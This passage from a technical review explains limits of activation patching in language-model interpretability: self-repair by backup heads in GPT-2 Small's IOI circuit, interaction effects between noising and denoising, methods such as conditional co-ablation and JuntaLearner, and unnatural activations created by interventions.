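Interventions avoid some of the problems with recordings. If a researcher sets one component's value directly, a hidden common cause can't create a false link between that component and another. But patching one component at a time works best when no other component compensates for the change, the patched component's effect doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is doing, and the patch leaves the network in a state it could normally reach. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly on one circuit in GPT-2 Small.

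### Heads that take over

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these heads, the *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers at once reduced this difference by only 5%.

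Other heads had taken over, an example of *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues used the name *backup name movers* for the eight heads that had the largest direct effect on the logit difference after the removal. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers beforehand. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

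Later studies treat these eight labels as ground truth, although nobody built the backups into the model deliberately. The labels may also be incomplete. To check the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences. Removing randomly chosen heads produced small gaps between the two, but a search for sets of heads that produced large gaps found one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

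### An OR gate and a dormant backup

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose two components, A and B, both send it a 1:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Removing one component at a time suggests that neither matters. The intervention-only method of Mazaheri and colleagues would also miss both arrows, because it starts by changing one variable at a time. A test of behavioural faithfulness wouldn't detect the missing component either, because a circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly.

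A and B are both active all the time, whereas a dormant backup responds only when the main component fails. This small generator has one:

P = x
K = s · max(x − P, 0)
Z = P + K

Here x is 1 if the prompt contains the relevant information and 0 if it doesn't. P normally equals x, so the backup K stays at zero. If a researcher removes P when x is 1, K rises to s and the output Z falls only from 1 to s. The violation strength is s. At s = 0.9, removing P lowers the output by 0.1, although P normally supplies all of it. (InterpBench's training discourages such backups, because patching a planted component has to change the output as the program specifies.)

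### What a patching effect contains

There are two ways to patch a component. *Noising* runs the model on the original prompt and gives the component its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with three unrelated names. *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores the component's original activation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction:

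noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Calculating it takes four runs:

interaction = Y(original) − Y(original, component corrupted) − Y(corrupted, component restored) + Y(corrupted)

Y is the output, such as the logit difference. The table applies this to the two systems above, to an AND gate (which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1), and to one of GPT-2's name movers. For the gates, the corrupted prompt sets both inputs to 0.

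| Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the OR gate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| P in the backup system, s = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| A in an AND gate | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |

The interaction is negative when other components can do the same job as the patched component, and positive when the patched component depends on them. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads but ranks 12th by noising, the more common test.

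Groups of heads also interact. Patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, rather than the 6.19 expected if the effects were additive. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it, favoring the wrong name, when the circuit is patched.

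Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the range the patch covers. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much those layers curve and how far the change of prompt moves the component and everything around it, so the choice of corrupted prompt matters. When they corrupted IOI prompts by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium only 0.15.

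They also measured interactions in 129 programs compiled with Tracr, where the circuit is known by construction. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero. A patching method can therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on interactions.

Switching from noising to denoising doesn't solve the problem, because denoising can miss components that depend on others. Nine heads in the IOI circuit help detect which name appears twice, but their output matters only if later heads use it, like one input to an AND gate. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only one of them that high. Fully separating a component's own effect from its interactions would require testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

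Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the interaction as a diagnostic. If it is near zero, noising and denoising agree about that component. If it is large, the component's apparent importance depends on the prompts and on what else is active, and a ranking of individual components may miss part of the mechanism.

The diagnostic doesn't identify which other components are involved. The four backups that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.2, one of the other labelled backups, behaves more like a backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. The eight labelled backups are therefore a mixed group, which matters for any method that treats them as the right answer.

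### Removing the main circuit first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for components that become important after the main circuit fails. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and store its output scores for every possible next token.
2. Remove each candidate head on its own and measure how much the scores change.
3. Remove the main circuit (here, the three name movers) and store the new scores.
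4. With the main circuit still missing, remove each candidate in turn and measure the change again.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a change is the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives those tokens. Raising every score equally does not count as a change, since it has no effect on the probabilities.

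In the backup system, K and an irrelevant component both have zero effect in step 2, but only K has an effect in step 4. Gong and colleagues use a similar system to prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three quantities can tell them apart.

An experiment on GPT-2 Small tested how well different scores separate Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads from the other 133 candidate heads. The table gives each score's AUROC (0.5 is chance).

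| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the name movers in recordings | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 |
| Growth in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.97 |

The subtraction helps, because the effect after removal alone scores only 0.76. But the labels are biased towards this kind of method, since Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effect after the same removal. The score in the last row, which is closest to their procedure, performs best. Only four of the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation are labelled backups, so the ranking is more useful as a shortlist than as a final answer.

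Recordings do almost as well as interventions here. However, removing the eight heads selected using the recordings was a worse match for the effect of removing the documented backups.

Two controls strengthen the case for conditional co-ablation. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. They also removed the name movers but held the method's top eight heads at their original activations, which stopped those heads from responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

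The evidence is weaker outside the labelled circuit. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues ran a small simulation with planted backups. Their method kept working when a backup mostly affected tokens other than the answer, whereas a gradient method got worse.

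### Searching without a known main circuit

Conditional co-ablation requires the user to supply the main circuit. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, avoid this by patching many sets of heads. Their method can also hold some later components, called *witnesses*, at their original activations so that they can't compensate.

In the backup system, K is normally zero. Holding K at zero while removing P lowers the output from 1 to 0, which reveals P's full role. This method fails on the OR gate because B is normally 1, and while B is held there, removing A doesn't change the output. Patching A and B together does reveal their joint effect.

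In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the backups had a larger noising effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14) when no witnesses were used. Averaging over sets of witnesses reversed the order, giving the name movers 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Trying every set of attention heads is impossible in a large model, so the JuntaLearner program learns which sets to try. It gives each head a score and repeatedly draws sets, favouring heads with high scores. It patches each set, measures how much task performance drops, and uses gradients to adjust the scores. The sets start large, which exposes joint effects, and then shrink, which helps separate the heads that matter from those that were just in the same set.

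The tests covered five tasks on each of three models. The models had no planted circuit, so the scores measure behaviour. *Necessity* is the damage from patching the circuit, and *specificity* is that damage minus the damage to other tasks. All scores give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
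| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned row is optimistic because it uses the best-scoring setting for each task and measure. Holding every eligible witness in place lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, so witnesses can't explain the method's results there. Starting with large sets helped on all three models. The clearest practical gain is speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head.

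These results leave open how much self-repair matters in practice. If it badly distorted every ranking, a method designed to handle it should have a larger advantage. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after a circuit for telling living things from objects was removed, a second search with EAP-IG found no compact backup in any of four models. That search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

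### Backup or counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many "backup" components are *counterweights*, which already oppose the main component in the intact model, rather than components that switch on when another fails. Removing the main component also removes the signal they respond to, so their opposition weakens and performance drops less than expected.

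To test this, they weakened the main signal in steps. They used four language models that judged statements true or false, and patched one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. If a later component switches on suddenly, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

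contribution = own part + γλ, with γ below zero

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, as labelled by Wang and colleagues, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

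This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of activations. But K in the backup system also grows linearly as P weakens, so a straight line is consistent with either a counterweight or a backup that responds gradually. The better evidence for counterweights is that some components work against the right answer before any intervention. The true/false components had no planted roles, and Ahmad and colleagues selected them for their links to words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

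### What patching one site at a time can miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which interactions are invisible when researchers patch one site, such as an attention head, at a time. Take two sites with activations a and b, where the first feeds the second so that b normally equals a. Both are 0 on the original prompt. Here are two possible rules for the output:

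Y1 = a + b
Y2 = a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a to 1 and let b respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set b to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set a to 1 and hold b at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set a to 1 and b to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the researcher patches only one site, either a or b − a is zero, so the rules agree whatever the patched value. They differ only when the researcher patches both sites.

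Kadu and colleagues measure how much single-site patching can miss by considering every rule that is a polynomial of degree three or less in the sites' activations. With two sites, such a rule has ten independent terms: 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Single-site patching can determine only seven independent combinations of their coefficients. The other three dimensions (30%) are undetectable, and are spanned by a(b − a), a²(b − a) and ab(b − a). With five sites, single-site patching determines 16 of the 56 dimensions, leaving 40 (71.4%) undetectable.

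These percentages describe a set of possible rules, not the share of a real network's behaviour that patching misses. They also depend on the proof's conditions that a single number describes each site and that the connections between sites are linear, apart from a constant. If the connection is a normalisation step instead, only terms of degree five or more can go undetected, and with a simple softmax connection, no polynomial term can.

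Connections in real models aren't exactly linear. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, single-site patching always gave some evidence of every cubic rule, but that evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites as when they patched one.

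They propose a direct test, which compares four outputs:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here u and v are replacement activations for the two sites, and 0 stands for the original activation. If T is zero, the second site's effect is the same whether or not the first has changed. With u = 1 and v = 2, the example gives T = 0 for Y1 and T = 4 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 2 for Y2.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to pairs of heads from the published IOI circuit. The first head in each pair normally steers a name mover away from the repeated name, and the second is a name mover. T was typically only 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest value in a typical run was 17%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small values. The researchers still call the result exploratory because numerical noise prevented a planned comparison with unrelated heads.

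The two heads can depend on each other even when T is small. The test fixes the name mover's output, so it excludes the first head's main effect, which is to change where the name mover attends. T would be zero in the backup system for the same reason. If a researcher sets both P and K, their contributions to Z add together, even though K would normally replace most of what P lost.

### Activations the network never produces

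Removing P also puts the backup system in a state, x = 1 with P = 0, that never occurs on ordinary prompts. P equals x on all of those prompts, so K never does anything. Whether K belongs in an explanation depends on whether the aim is to describe the network's normal behaviour or its behaviour after damage. GPT-2's backups are a less extreme case because they are active even before the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference as 0.57 before the removal and 1.68 afterwards.

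Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* how easily patching creates unnatural activations. Suppose a layer's natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. The paper also compares natural and altered activations for three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, and finds a mismatch for each.

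Such a mismatch is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show this. It assigns inputs to class A if a score is above zero and to class B otherwise, and one of its units computes

max(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4, 0)

This unit is zero on all four natural inputs:

| Activation (h1, h2, h3, h4) | Class | Unit's output |
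|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), after patching | B changed to A | 0.5 |

The patch adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation. The network's answer changes to A, but the whole score comes from a unit that never helps to recognise a natural example of class A. The patch therefore works through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to tell the classes apart, even though the result appears to confirm the normal one.

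A patch that appears harmless in one context can also change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest reporting how far patched activations stray from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. Trying several kinds of replacement is another useful check. In Gong and colleagues' work, AUROC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 whether they replaced activations with zeros, averages, samples from other prompts or random noise.

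Grant and colleagues add a training penalty to methods that learn which part of an activation to patch. The penalty keeps the patched activation close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a synthetic task with ten known classes, it cut the mismatch between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that a smaller mismatch makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.
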